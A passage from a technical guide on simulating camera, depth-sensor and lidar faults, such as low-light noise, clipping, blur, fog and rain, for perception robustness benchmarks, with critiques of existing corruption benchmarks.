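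The "shot noise" in ImageNet-C fits processed images worse. The version of its code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, draws a Poisson count directly from the pixel value, with 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 photons at white for the five severity levels. This makes the noise in pixel values about three times stronger at white than at v = 0.1, although the formula above implies it should be slightly weaker. The code leaves the average brightness almost unchanged, so its output corresponds to a dark scene after amplification. The hundredfold dimming in the worked example leaves 46 electrons at white, between the first and second severity levels.

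*3D Common Corruptions* includes both low-light noise and "ISO noise". For low-light noise, Kar and colleagues lower the pixel values and then add Poisson-Gaussian noise, which is the right order. The paper's main text doesn't mention converting to linear light, so anyone reusing the code should check it for this step. Their ISO noise keeps the photon noise fixed and varies only the electronic noise. Photographers usually raise the ISO because there is less light, which also increases the relative photon noise, so this corruption is closer to a comparison of good and bad electronics.

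The "darkness" corruption in *MultiCorrupt* is Poisson-Gaussian noise with an intensity setting of 25, 12 or 5. ImageNet-C's shot noise uses the same values for its middle three levels. If the setting works the same way in both, a white pixel at the darkest level has an SNR of at most 2.2.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang et al., 2026), which tests models that answer questions about videos, comes closest to the full procedure. It renders night in linear light, with less ambient light, approximate headlights and street lamps, glare, and signal-dependent noise. The lamps matter because night also changes where the light comes from, which a dimming factor can't reproduce. Across 23 models, synthetic night lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and plain underexposure by 9.6. The two corruptions use different videos and one fixed strength each, so these figures don't show that underexposure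 is the harder condition.

### Evidence on the realism of noise models

Wei and colleagues tested noise models by training the same noise-removal network several times, each time on clean raw images with a different kind of synthetic noise added, and then running it on real photographs taken in the dark. More realistic training noise should make the network better at removing real noise. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, which rise as the output gets closer to a long-exposure photograph of the same scene.

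| Noise in the training images | 1/100 of the exposure | 1/300 of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian | 39.47 | 31.80 |
| Gaussian with variance that rises with brightness | 40.44 | 32.26 |
| Poisson-Gaussian | 41.26 | 33.68 |
| Poisson, with long-tailed read noise | 41.64 | 34.56 |
| The same, with colour bias | 42.55 | 36.29 |
| The same, with row noise and rounding | 42.75 | 36.46 |
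| Real noise | 42.76 | 36.48 |

The full model is practically as good as real noise. The Poisson-Gaussian model falls short by 1.5 dB at 1/100 of the exposure and by 2.8 dB at 1/300. In that model, drawing from a true Poisson distribution beats the Gaussian replacement by 0.8 dB at 1/100 and 1.4 dB at 1/300. Colour bias brings the largest single gain at 1/300, but the first version of the model, published in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020), did not include it.

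However, this ranking may not carry over to a perception benchmark. A wrong tint lowers a decibel score heavily but may hardly affect a detector. Including row noise raised the score by only about 0.1 dB or less, but stripes might disturb a tracker more than that suggests. The same paper also counted the objects that recognition software found per image, which is a test closer to perception. The software found 1.55 in the noisy dark photographs and 4.23 in the long exposures. After noise removal, it found 3.17 with the network trained on the second kind of noise in the table and 3.43 with the one trained on the full model. The two networks rank in the same order as they did by decibel score, but the difference is modest.

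Wei and colleagues also passed the noisy raw images through colour correction and a response curve measured on a real camera, then trained networks on the results. At a hundredth of the exposure, networks trained with the full noise model reached 24.45 dB, compared with 24.63 dB for those trained with real noise and 21.08 dB for those trained with the Gaussian with rising variance. This supports adding noise before the tone curve, at least when the curve is known.

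The noise model's parameter values matter, as does its form. Networks trained on real noise from one Sony camera did worse on two Canon cameras than networks trained on the table's second kind of noise with calibrated parameters. But parameters drawn from three other cameras worked about as well as parameters calibrated for the target camera. Matching the exact camera seems less important than avoiding the quirks of a single camera.

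Calibration is easy for anyone who can save raw frames. Wei and colleagues took frames in a dark room with the lens cap on and the shortest exposure, so that they contained only electronic noise. They also photographed evenly lit white paper, out of focus. Plotting the variance of the white paper frames against their brightness gives a straight line whose slope is the gain g. Many surveillance cameras save only processed video, and Wei and colleagues say their method can't handle such footage. Anyone building a benchmark from it has to choose plausible values of E and σ and state them.

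The plain Poisson-Gaussian model is probably good enough for the courtyard at dusk. At gains near 100, modelling colour bias and long-tailed read noise is worth the extra work.

### Sensor saturation and lost highlights

A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its full-well capacity. The analog-to-digital converter also has a maximum output, and at high gain the signal reaches that limit first. In the worked example, a pixel at a gain of 100 turns white at 46 electrons, although it could hold thousands. Night scenes therefore clip easily, because the gain needed to make the ground visible also saturates every lamp.

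Every pixel that receives light above the saturation level records the same maximum value, so both texture and noise disappear in saturated areas. A lamp 20 times brighter than the saturation level appears as a flat white patch in a real image. If a program adds noise after clipping, grey speckles cover the lamp, because the clipped pixels are exactly at the maximum and half of the random noise values lower them.

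Sensor saturation also changes colours. If each channel clips at 1, an orange lamp with linear red, green and blue values of 4, 2 and 0.5 is recorded as 1, 1 and 0.5, which is yellow.

Blooming occurs when a full pixel spills electrons into its neighbours. In older CCD sensors, this causes bright streaks along the columns. Most modern sensors have drains that carry off the excess charge, so the glow around a lamp in their images comes mainly from light scattering in the lens. For such a camera, the builder should spread a small share of each lamp's light over the surrounding pixels before clipping. Simulating blooming makes sense only if the rig's cameras show it.

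Overexposure multiplies the light, but *MultiCorrupt* adds 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 to each pixel's brightness value, the largest of its three colour values. Adding 0.5 turns everything above mid-grey white and turns black into mid-grey. In a real exposure, turning mid-grey white would take about 4.6 times the light. That would raise a shadow from 0.1 to only 0.2, make shadows less noisy and leave black unchanged. Adding brightness looks more like stray light or haze. He and colleagues instead scale the intensity, apply a tone curve and clip the result. The 23 models lost an average of 5.7 percentage points on these overexposed videos.

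Clipping in the source recording sets a limit that no later step can remove. Suppose two window panes are 3 and 6 times brighter than the ceiling. Both are stored as 1. If the builder dims the scene tenfold, both become 0.1, but a camera in the dimmer scene would have recorded 0.3 and 0.6 and shown the panes as different. In general,

min(L, 1) / k ≠ min(L / k, 1) whenever L > 1

Many different brightnesses produce the same stored value in a clipped pixel, so darkened images contain lamps and windows that are far too dim. A network can fill in a plausible value, but it is guessing. The builder can choose an overcast recording with few clipped pixels, as the specification does, and mask those that remain. If the test includes lamps, it is more honest to assign them a stated brightness in linear light before dimming the image.

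Automatic exposure complicates this, because in a dim scene the camera first lengthens the exposure and then raises the gain. Suppose one of the rig's cameras exposes for 2 ms in daylight and the light then falls to a hundredth (illustrative values). At 15 frames per second, the camera can extend the exposure to about 60 ms, which brings the 1,000-electron pixel back up to 300 electrons, and a gain of 3.3 restores its original brightness. The SNR is about 17, instead of 1.7 at 2 ms, but a vehicle moving at 1 m/s travels 6 cm during the exposure instead of 2 mm. Depending on the camera's settings, the same dusk gives either a sharp, very noisy image or a fairly clean, blurred one, so a simulated image that combines a long exposure with no blur and heavy noise would match neither.

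The builder should therefore write down the exposure policy, meaning the longest exposure, the highest gain, and what happens beyond them. Past both limits the picture goes dark, and Wei and colleagues warn that automatic exposure fails in very low light. A bright object, such as a headlight turning towards the camera, makes the camera cut the exposure. The rest of the courtyard then becomes dark and noisy, and the headlight may still be clipped.

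### The other meaning of "saturate"

The "saturate" corruption in ImageNet-C's extended set changes the vividness of colours and does not refer to pixels reaching their maximum value. The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* lists it after the 15 main types, with speckle noise, Gaussian blur and spatter. Later benchmarks have kept the name. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) list "Saturate" under colour, with brightness and contrast, in their set of corruptions for medical images, and attribute such variations to differences in lighting and scanners.

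The two meanings of "saturation" can have opposite effects on an image. A reddish surface with linear values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 becomes more vivid if a program changes them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If the camera instead receives 2.5 times as much light, all three channels reach the ceiling and the surface turns white. A model's score on "saturate" therefore does not measure how well it handles headlights. In the rig's files, "clipped highlights" is a safer name for the sensor fault.

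## Simulating blur and rain in camera images

Unlike noise and clipping, blur and rain depend on distance and on movement during the exposure, which a single image doesn't record. The benchmark builder has to get this information from a depth map or neighbouring frames, or make assumptions about it.

Blur and rain both mix light from different places, so the mixing should be computed on linear light values. An equal mix of white and black gives a pixel value of 0.73 after the usual tone curve. Averaging the stored pixel values instead gives 0.5, which is too dark, and the error is most obvious around lamps and other bright spots.

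### Defocus

A lens brings light from one distance to a sharp point. Light from nearer or farther points spreads over a disc on the sensor, whose diameter is

C = f² · |d − p| / (N · d · (p − f))

where f is the focal length, p the distance in focus, d the distance of the object, and N the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening). Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, use this formula to blur raindrops near the camera. Dividing C by the width of a pixel gives the blur in pixels.

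Depth affects blur much more in some cameras than in others. The blur discs below are for illustrative cameras with an f-number of 2 and pixels 3 micrometres wide.

| Distance of the object | 25 mm lens, focused at 3 m | 4 mm lens, focused at 3 m | 4 mm lens, focused at 0.3 m by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 35 pixels | 0.9 pixels | 7.2 pixels |
| 3 m | 0 | 0 | 8.1 pixels |
| 6 m | 17.5 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 8.6 pixels |

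The 4 mm lens has a field of view of about 70 degrees, which would suit the courtyard, and it keeps the whole courtyard sharp when focused correctly. If a knock moves the focus close to the lens, everything blurs by nearly the same amount, so blurring the whole image with one disc is a fair model of this fault. A single disc would be badly wrong for the 25 mm lens, because a vehicle at 3 m stays sharp while the wall behind it blurs.

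Oei and colleagues use one disc with a radius of 6 pixels, and He and colleagues use a Gaussian blur. The difference is most visible on small bright objects. An out-of-focus lamp looks like a flat disc with a clear edge, but a Gaussian blur turns it into a soft blob.

*3D Common Corruptions* makes the blur depend on depth. Kar and colleagues split the scene into layers by distance, choose a near or far region to keep in focus, blur each layer according to its distance from that region, and recombine the layers with soft edges. This takes little computing time. A batch of 128 small images took 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform defocus.

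To check the result, they produced the same effect on 200 images with Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program, and ran a model that estimates surface orientation on both versions. The model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Uniform defocus matched the commercial program less well. Because both versions are synthetic, the test shows that their method agrees with the commercial program, but it is weaker evidence that the method matches real lenses.

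### Motion blur

A pixel adds up the light that falls on it during the exposure. If L(x, t) is the light at pixel x at time t, and T is the exposure time, the recorded value is

I(x) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ L(x, t) dt

Programs replace the integral with an average over several moments. The methods differ in where they get the images for those moments.

The simplest way to simulate motion blur is to average copies of one image shifted along a straight line, which is the same as applying a uniform kernel. This approximates a slight camera rotation well, because rotation shifts near and far objects by about the same amount. If wind turns one of the courtyard's camera poles by 0.1 degrees during the exposure, the whole image smears by about 2 pixels.

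A camera that travels is another matter. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 80 km/h with an exposure of 66 ms, one of the settings in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*. It covers

ΔZ = (80 / 3.6) · 0.066 ≈ 1.47 m

Everything in the image moves away from the centre of expansion, the point towards which the camera is heading. A point at depth Z that starts r pixels from this centre ends up at r · Z / (Z − ΔZ), so its trail has the length

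r · ΔZ / (Z − ΔZ)

For r = 300 pixels, the trail is about 52 pixels long at a depth of 10 m and 9 pixels long at 50 m. Its direction also changes across the image, and there is no blur at the centre, so a single kernel cannot reproduce the effect.

Zoom blur, another standard corruption, smears the image in the right direction for a camera moving forward but ignores depth. Oei and colleagues average an image with copies enlarged by up to about 1.24 times. The largest copy shifts a point 300 pixels from the centre by 72 pixels, whatever the point's distance from the camera. A camera would have to move 1.9 m to enlarge an object 10 m away that much, and 9.7 m for an object 50 m away, so one exposure can't produce both.

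Depth-based reprojection can simulate the blur caused by a moving camera. Hefny and colleagues use the depth map to place each pixel in 3D space, move the camera forward by ΔZ, project the point back into the image and blur along the line between the two positions. They assume that the camera doesn't rotate, that nothing in the scene moves and that all rows of the sensor are exposed at once. Kar and colleagues turn the image into a cloud of coloured points and render views along a chosen camera path, which can also run sideways. As the camera moves, gaps open up behind near objects, and a network fills them with estimated content before the program averages the views.

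The simulated exposure time is worth checking against the base dataset. Hefny and colleagues use a 66 ms setting on the driving dataset KITTI, for which Tremblay and colleagues give an exposure of 2 ms. At 2 ms and 80 km/h, the trail at 10 m is only 1.3 pixels. A 66 ms exposure would suit a much darker scene, unless the lens had a dark filter or a very small aperture. The simulated image of a sunny street with long trails is therefore an unlikely photograph, although it does isolate the effect of blur.

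Averaging neighbouring frames needs no depth map and captures the motion of objects as well as the camera. He et al. use this method and add some simulated camera shake. However, at the rig's 15 frames per second, the vehicle can move 6.7 cm between frames, or about 30 pixels at a distance of 3 m with the 4 mm lens. If each frame had a short exposure, averaging two of them produces two transparent vehicles instead of one smeared vehicle. Averaging five frames covers more than a quarter of a second, but no exposure at this frame rate can last longer than 67 ms.

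Recording at a higher frame rate solves the problem. At 240 frames per second, a 60 ms exposure spans about 14 frames, and the vehicle moves less than 2 pixels between consecutive frames. Averaging the frames also removes most of their noise, which is another reason to add sensor noise afterwards.

The cameras in the example rig stand still while the vehicle moves, which is the opposite of what Hefny and colleagues assume. Oei and colleagues estimate optical flow, which is the displacement of each pixel between frames, and average the image along that displacement. Their method blurs moving objects, but it is inaccurate at the objects' outlines. A background pixel beside a moving vehicle has no displacement, so the formula leaves it unchanged even if the vehicle passes over it during the exposure, whereas real blur would spread the vehicle's light onto it.

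A better method for the rig is to cut the vehicle out of the frame, paste it onto an empty background at successive points along its motion-capture path, and average the resulting images. With a fixed camera, the background can come from a frame in which the vehicle is elsewhere.

Blur can also make the position label inaccurate. If the vehicle's 6 cm trail from a 60 ms exposure runs forward from the labelled position, its middle is 3 cm ahead of the label, a noticeable bias when the clean error is 10 cm. The builder should either centre the trail on the labelled position or move the label to the vehicle's position halfway through the exposure.

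### Haze

Fog and distant rain weaken the light from an object and add light of their own. The standard model, which goes back to the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−β · d)

where J is the clear image in linear light, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance in metres and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. The extinction coefficient β sets the density. Hefny and colleagues derive it from the visibility V:

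β = 3.912 / V

At a visibility of 50 m, β is 0.078 per metre. For an object 25 m away, t is e^(−1.96), so about 14 per cent of its light reaches the camera. If two of its surfaces have brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.1, the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.06. With A at 0.8, both end up at roughly 0.7, a pale grey, and noise or compression can easily hide the remaining contrast.

The constant 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, which comes from defining visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 2 per cent. Other programs put the limit at 5 per cent, including the one that Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) used for fog in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*. Oei and colleagues also use 5 per cent, so their constant is ln(20), or about 3.0. Under that definition, a visibility of 50 m lets 22 per cent of the light through at 25 m, and matching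 the fog density that the first formula gives for 50 m requires a nominal visibility of 38 m. Images labelled "50 m fog" in two benchmarks can therefore show different fog densities.

The formula also assumes even daylight. At night, most of the light in the fog comes from lamps and is strongest around them and in headlight beams, so a single value of A can't represent it.

### The four parts of rain

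Falling raindrops near the camera appear as streaks. Distant drops are too small for the camera to resolve individually, so they merge into a haze. Drops that land on the lens or its housing distort part of the view, and wet surfaces become darker and more reflective.

The haze matters less than one might expect. Tremblay and colleagues calculate the share of light that passes through the rain as

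t = e^(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. They don't give the unit of d beside the formula, but it has to be kilometres. In metres, rain of 50 mm/h would block almost 99 per cent of the light within a single metre. With d in kilometres, the same rain lets 81 per cent through at 50 m and 98 per cent at 5 m. A car's camera would lose some contrast on distant traffic, but in the courtyard the haze is practically invisible.

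Streaks take more work. The method that Halder and colleagues introduced, and that Tremblay and colleagues developed further, draws them in seven steps after adding the haze:

1. **Rainfall rate.** The user chooses R. Halder and colleagues describe about 10 mm/h as moderate and more than 50 mm/h as heavy.
2. **Drop sizes.** The program draws diameters from a distribution measured in Ottawa. In its usual form, the Marshall-Palmer distribution, the number of drops per cubic metre and per millimetre of diameter D is 8,000 · e^(−4.1 · R^(−0.21) · D). This gives about 150 drops larger than 1 mm in a cubic metre at 5 mm/h and about 730 at 50 mm/h. The program leaves smaller drops to the haze.
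3. **Paths.** A simulator works out where each drop is at the start and end of the exposure, and where both points lie in the image. It takes the camera's own motion into account, so the streaks slant correctly when a car is moving.
4. **Appearance.** Falling drops wobble, which gives their streaks an uneven pattern. The program takes a matching streak from a collection of 20, each with 10 forms of wobble, and stretches it between the two points.
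5. **Lighting.** A drop works like a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from a field of 165 degrees, much of it outside the picture. The program estimates the surroundings from the image. It gives the streak 94 per cent of the average brightness in the drop's field of view and adds 6 per cent of the average over all directions.
6. **Blending.** The program applies the defocus disc to the streak and mixes it with the hazy background.
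7. **Brightness.** It scales the finished image back to its original average, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Blending determines how visible the rain is. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I_rain = (1 − α · τ / T) · I_haze + S · τ / τ₀

Here α is the opacity of the streak, S its brightness, T the exposure time and τ the time the drop spends in front of one pixel. The value of τ for the stored streak image is τ₀, and dividing by it corrects for the different exposure. Each pixel receives background light for most of the exposure and light from the drop for a short part of it.

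A 2 mm drop falls at about 6.5 m/s and passes a given point in 0.3 ms, so it covers a pixel for 15 per cent of a 2 ms exposure. If the drop's brightness is 0.6, a dark wall at 0.10 rises to 0.18, while a bright sky at 0.80 falls to 0.77. Streaks are therefore visible against dark backgrounds but nearly vanish against the sky. In a 60 ms exposure, the drop covers the pixel for only 0.5 per cent of the time, and even the wall hardly changes. The courtyard's cameras would record few visible streaks at dusk, except where a lamp lights the drops.

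The streaks and the motion blur must use the same exposure time. If the renderer draws streaks that already include the drops' motion, blurring the finished image would blur them twice. The builder should then depart from the usual order and blur the hazy background before adding the streaks.

### Rendered rain and pasted streaks

The simpler alternative is to overlay pale lines on the image to represent rain. These lines usually have the same strength over a wall as over the sky. Their density doesn't correspond to any rainfall rate, and their length doesn't depend on the exposure time.

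Halder and colleagues asked 35 participants to rate the realism of rain in photographs and synthetic images on a scale from 0 to 1. Real rain scored 0.78 and their rendering scored 0.57. The best images from three older synthetic datasets scored 0.41, 0.31 and 0.12.

In a later study with 67 participants, though, Tremblay and colleagues found that a neural network produced more convincing rain than physical rendering did. They had trained the network to translate clear street scenes into rainy ones, and its images scored 0.68, compared with 0.44 for rendered rain and 0.77 for photographs. The network made roads look wet and skies look grey, which the renderer did not. But it also added the reflection of a nonexistent pole to a road, and it blurred whole images, probably because its training photographs contained drops on the lens. Users also can't choose the amount of rain it produces. Adding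 rendered streaks to the network's output gave them that control but lowered the score to 0.52.

The physical renderer is the better of the two for a benchmark, because knowing how much rain was added matters more than making it look convincing. However, the ratings show that much of the impression of rain comes from things other than streaks.

Particle-based rendering can also produce the wrong amount of rain. Oei and colleagues move raindrops through space as they do snowflakes, but the drops cover about 90 per cent of all pixels. In Halder and colleagues' photographs of heavy rain, visible streaks are sparse. A model may therefore fail on the simulated images because of a density of streaks that rarely occurs in practice.

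Damage from rain streaks is also less regular than damage from fog. Halder and colleagues describe the streaks' effect on object detection as chaotic, because streaks cover objects at random. A few short clips with one random seed could give a misleading score, so a benchmark needs more clips or seeds for rain than for fog.

### Drops on the lens and wet ground

Real recordings suggest that streaks may not be the main problem. Tremblay and colleagues separated the rainy images in nuScenes, a driving dataset, from the clear ones. The rainy images were dark, with heavy cloud and unfocused drops on the lens, but they showed no falling rain. One detector still scored only about half as high on them as on the clear images. Visible streaks account for none of this gap, and some of it may be due to the different streets in the two sets rather than to rain.

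A drop on the housing bends light and lies far out of focus. A drop 3 mm wide and 2 cm in front of the rig's 4 mm lens would be about 200 pixels wide in a sharp image, and defocus would smear its edge over about 130 pixels. It would appear as a large, soft patch that shows a distorted view of the scene. To imitate this distortion, He and colleagues move pixels around within fixed drop shapes. Hefny and colleagues draw soft, dark spots for all kinds of dirt, including water. Dark spots suit mud better than water, because clean water redirects light and absorbs hardly any.

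Wet ground is the hardest part of rain to add to an existing image, because a reflection depends on the shape and material of every surface and on objects that may lie outside the picture. The physical renderer leaves out wet surfaces and splashes. He et al. approximate reflections on wet roads using rules of thumb about where the road is.

Omitting the wet look of a rainy scene seems to matter. When Tremblay and colleagues combined rendered streaks with the wet look produced by the network, a depth-estimation model's error was 80 to 100 per cent higher than with the same streaks alone. The network's other changes, such as blur, may explain some of the increase.

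A simpler solution in the courtyard is to hose down the paving, record the vehicle on the wet ground in dry weather, and add synthetic drops and streaks to the recordings. The original recordings serve as the clean control. This method covers only the cameras, because rain affects depth sensors and microphones through different mechanisms.

### What poor depth maps do to the result

The accuracy of simulated haze, motion blur from a travelling camera and depth-dependent defocus depends on the accuracy of the depth map. Kar and colleagues tested the effect of using estimated depth on 1,280 indoor images with known depth. They generated three corruptions from both the true depth and the estimates of a network that had not been trained on these scenes. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Estimated depth is therefore usable, at least indoors, but individual corrupted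 images can still be quite inaccurate.

Scale errors in the depth map are the mildest kind, because the images remain plausible and only the severity of the corruption is wrong. If every distance is 20 per cent too large, fog is too thick, and a nominal visibility of 50 m looks like 42 m. Motion blur is too weak. In the driving example, a point at 10 m that the depth map places at 12 m gets a trail of 42 pixels instead of 52.

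Depth estimates from stereo cameras become less accurate with distance. Oei and colleagues report an average error of 1.09 pixels in disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images. For an illustrative stereo pair with lenses 12 cm apart and the 4 mm lens described above, this gives a depth error of about 6 cm at 3 m, which would hardly affect the courtyard scene, but nearly 3 m at 20 m, which would affect a street scene.

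Depth errors at the outlines of objects do more harm. At a visibility of 50 m, fog should let through 46 per cent of the light from an object 10 m away and 2 per cent of the light from a wall behind it, 50 m away. If the depth map is a few pixels out of line with the image, a strip of wall beside the object gets the object's depth and keeps 46 per cent of its light instead of 2 per cent. This leaves a crisp rim that no real fog produces, and a detector could use it to find the object. Halder and colleagues consider alignment more important than exact distances, and they filter their depth maps so that the edges follow those in the colour image.

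Many depth cameras store a zero where they measured nothing, for example on glass, on very dark surfaces or in the sky. At a depth of zero, the haze formula leaves these pixels clear, and the motion blur formula gives a meaningless trail. The builder has to fill these gaps before using the depth map, with a very large distance for the sky and values from the surrounding surface elsewhere.

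## Simulating faults in depth cameras and lidar

A depth sensor's faults depend on how it measures distance, so the builder needs to know the sensor type before writing any corruption code.

### How the sensors measure distance

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and looks for the same point in both. Closer points have a larger disparity, or shift between the images. A structured-light camera has a projector in place of one of the two cameras. The projector casts a known infrared pattern, so the camera can find matches even on a blank wall. *Kinect Range Sensing* (Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb, 2015) describes the first Microsoft Kinect, which works this way. The Kinect's projector and infrared camera are 7.5 cm apart. The device compares patches of 9 × 9 pixels with the stored pattern and resolves disparity to an eighth of a pixel.

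A time-of-flight camera measures how long its own light takes to return. Most such cameras vary the brightness of their light at a high frequency F and measure the phase shift φ of the returning light, which gives the distance

d = c · φ / (4π · F)

where c is the speed of light. The phase starts again after a full cycle, so distances repeat every c / 2F. At 20 MHz that is 7.5 m, and a wall 9 m away appears at 1.5 m. The second Kinect extends its range by measuring at three frequencies.

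Lidar usually times short pulses along narrow beams instead and returns a list of points.

### Why stereo errors grow with distance

If f is the focal length in pixels, b the baseline (the distance between the two lenses) and m the disparity, then d = f · b / m. A small disparity error δm changes the distance by (f · b / m²) · δm. Replacing m with f · b / d gives

δd = d² · δm / (f · b)

For example, a stereo camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a baseline of 5 cm and a disparity error of 0.1 pixels has a depth error of about 3 mm at 1 m and 5 cm at 4 m. Error also grows with the square of distance in structured-light cameras, and *Noise in Structured-Light Stereo Depth Cameras* (2015) traces this to how these cameras work.

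Gaussian noise of constant size can therefore match this sensor at only one distance. Noise of 13 mm is correct at 2 m, four times too strong at 1 m and four times too weak at 4 m. A fusion model that relies too heavily on distant readings would do better on such a benchmark than in the courtyard.

Running an image corruption on the depth map is worse:

- ImageNet-C's shot noise grows with the square root of the pixel value. Between 1 m and 4 m it doubles, while the stereo error grows sixteenfold.
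- Extra brightness moves the whole scene away from the camera.
- Blur joins a vehicle to the wall behind it with a ramp of points in empty space.
- Added noise turns missing readings, if the file stores them as zeros, into objects just in front of the lens.

Time-of-flight noise depends on how much light returns to the camera. With A electrons from the camera's own light and B from the background, shot noise makes the distance error proportional to √(A + B) / A. Since A falls with the square of the distance, the error should grow in proportion to distance at night and to its square in strong sun. Real cameras can depart from this. *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024) found that the noise of the second-generation Kinect changed little with distance compared with that of two structured-light cameras.

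### Holes, edges and stray light

Holes appear where too little light returns. Dark materials absorb it, and shiny or tilted surfaces send it elsewhere. *Object Modelling with a Handheld RGB-D Camera* (2015) puts the point at which Kinect data quickly deteriorate at a tilt of about 60 degrees. Structured light also leaves shadows where an object blocks the projector. According to Sarbolandi and colleagues, such gaps cover around 20 per cent of a static scene for the first Kinect and around 5 per cent for the second. The width of a shadow in pixels is the difference in disparity between the object and its background:

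f · b · (1/d_near − 1/d_far)

For the example camera, a vehicle 2 m away in front of a wall 4 m away has a shadow 7.5 pixels wide, on one side only.

At the edge of an object, a time-of-flight pixel can receive light from both the object and the background. The measured distance then falls where there is no surface, a fault known as a flying pixel. Suppose half of a pixel covers the edge of a vehicle 2 m away and the other half covers an equally reflective wall 4 m away. The wall is twice as far away, so it returns a quarter as much light. With light modulated at 20 MHz, adding the two returning waves gives a distance of 2.30 m, 30 cm behind the vehicle's edge. Structured-light readings tend to jump between the two surfaces instead, which makes outlines jagged.

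Light can also reach a time-of-flight camera after bouncing off a second surface, typically in a corner, and the longer path makes the measured distance too long. *DeepToF* (2018) observes that this error leaves the main structure of the depth map intact. The corner therefore looks smooth and plausible but lies in the wrong place, an effect that independent noise on each pixel can't reproduce.

Infrared light in sunlight can wash out a projected pattern, and Sarbolandi and colleagues consider structured light hard to use outdoors. Time-of-flight cameras can subtract a steady background, but the background's shot noise remains. If the exposure is too long, the pixels saturate and leave holes in the depth map.

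Interference matters for the example rig because three depth cameras light the same courtyard. Overlapping infrared patterns are very difficult to separate. Sarbolandi and colleagues cite one remedy, shaking each camera with a motor so that its pattern looks blurred to the others. Time-of-flight cameras can use different frequencies. Before choosing the base recordings, the builder should film the empty courtyard with one camera's light on and then with all three. Any difference between the depth maps is interference that the "clean" data already contain.

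### A simulation procedure

Each depth camera on the rig has its own infrared light, but the specification doesn't include the camera type.

1. **Choose the sensor type** and take the focal length and baseline, or the light's frequency, from the data sheet. Store the positions of existing holes so that no later step fills them.
2. **Add noise that depends on distance.** For stereo and structured light, convert each distance to disparity and add the noise there, and the quadratic growth follows by itself. Neighbouring pixels share most of their matching patch, so their errors are similar. Smoothing the noise over the width of a patch imitates this, but the builder must then scale it back up to the intended strength.
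3. **Remove weak returns.** Estimate the returning light as ρ · cos θ / d², where ρ is the reflectance and θ the tilt of the surface, and make a hole where it falls below a threshold. A tyre that reflects 5 per cent returns as little light at 1 m as a wall that reflects 80 per cent does at 4 m. Where the depth camera also saves an infrared image, that image is a better guide to ρ than the colour image, since a fabric that looks black can be bright in infrared.
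4. **Corrupt the edges.** Find the jumps in depth. For structured light, shift the outline sideways by a pixel or so at random and cut out the shadow on the correct side. For time of flight, mix the two surfaces as in the example above, and do this before step 2, because the light mixes before the sensor measures it.
5. **Quantise.** Round the disparity to the sensor's smallest step and convert it back to distance. Steps of an eighth of a pixel are 4 mm apart at 1 m and 7 cm apart at 4 m for the illustrative camera, so a distant wall breaks up into flat layers. Then delete readings outside the sensor's range.

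A flat board is enough to calibrate the noise. *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera* (2024) measures how much the readings scatter on a board at various distances and angles, excluding its edges, and fits a model to these measurements. The board has to be very flat. In *Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data*, even heavy paper bent enough that the researchers subtracted a smoothed surface before measuring the noise.

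As with colour images, noise already in the recording can mask the mildest corruption levels. At 4 m, the example camera's depth maps contain 5 cm of noise before the builder adds any. They also contain the real sensor's holes and bad edges.

### Lost beams and crosstalk in lidar

*MSC-Bench* includes three faults that affect only the lidar, each at three levels. It drops 8, 16 or 20 beams from the 32-beam lidar of nuScenes to represent a switch to a sensor with fewer beams. It adds crosstalk, meaning false points caused by another lidar's pulses, at settings of 3, 7 and 12 per cent. It also removes 75, 85 or 95 per cent of the readings in some of the echoes.

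The last of these had little effect on the six object detectors on its own, though it sounds the most drastic, whereas dropping beams made them considerably worse. Geometry may explain why. For example, if 32 beams span 40 degrees, they are about 45 cm apart at a distance of 20 m, and three or four of them hit a car 1.5 m high. With every second beam gone, only one or two do. Which beams disappear therefore matters as much as how many, and the builder should record which ones were dropped. Dirt on the housing would block neighbouring directions, while a failed laser would leave one gap at a fixed angle.

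### Rain in lidar

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, add rain to clear lidar scans. The main input is the rainfall rate R in millimetres per hour. For each point at distance d, the program first calculates how strong the object's echo would be:

P = ρ · e^(−2αd) / d²

The factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the rain twice. LISA computes the extinction coefficient α from the drop sizes and the physics of scattering. Kilic and colleagues check this against a simpler formula, which gives α as 1.45 · R^0.64 decibels per kilometre. The weakest echo the lidar can detect is 0.9 / d_max², where d_max is the sensor's maximum range, here 120 m.

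At 50 mm/h, the simpler formula gives an attenuation of 17.7 decibels per kilometre, or 0.0041 per metre. This reduces the maximum detection range from 120 m to 85 m for a sign that reflects 90 per cent of the light, and from 40 m to 35 m for a car that reflects 10 per cent.

LISA then scatters random drops along the beam, with more farther out, where the beam is wider, and finds the drop with the strongest echo. A drop 2 mm wide reflects only about 2 per cent of the light that hits it. But at 1 m from the sensor the beam is 3 mm wide, and the drop's echo is about 140 times stronger than that of the dark car at the limit of its range. A drop's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the car's echo is stronger than that of any drop beyond 3.5 m, and false points cluster near the sensor.

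Each point ends up in one of three states:

- **Lost**, if neither the object nor any drop returns a detectable echo.
- **False**, if a drop's echo is stronger than the object's. The point moves to the drop.
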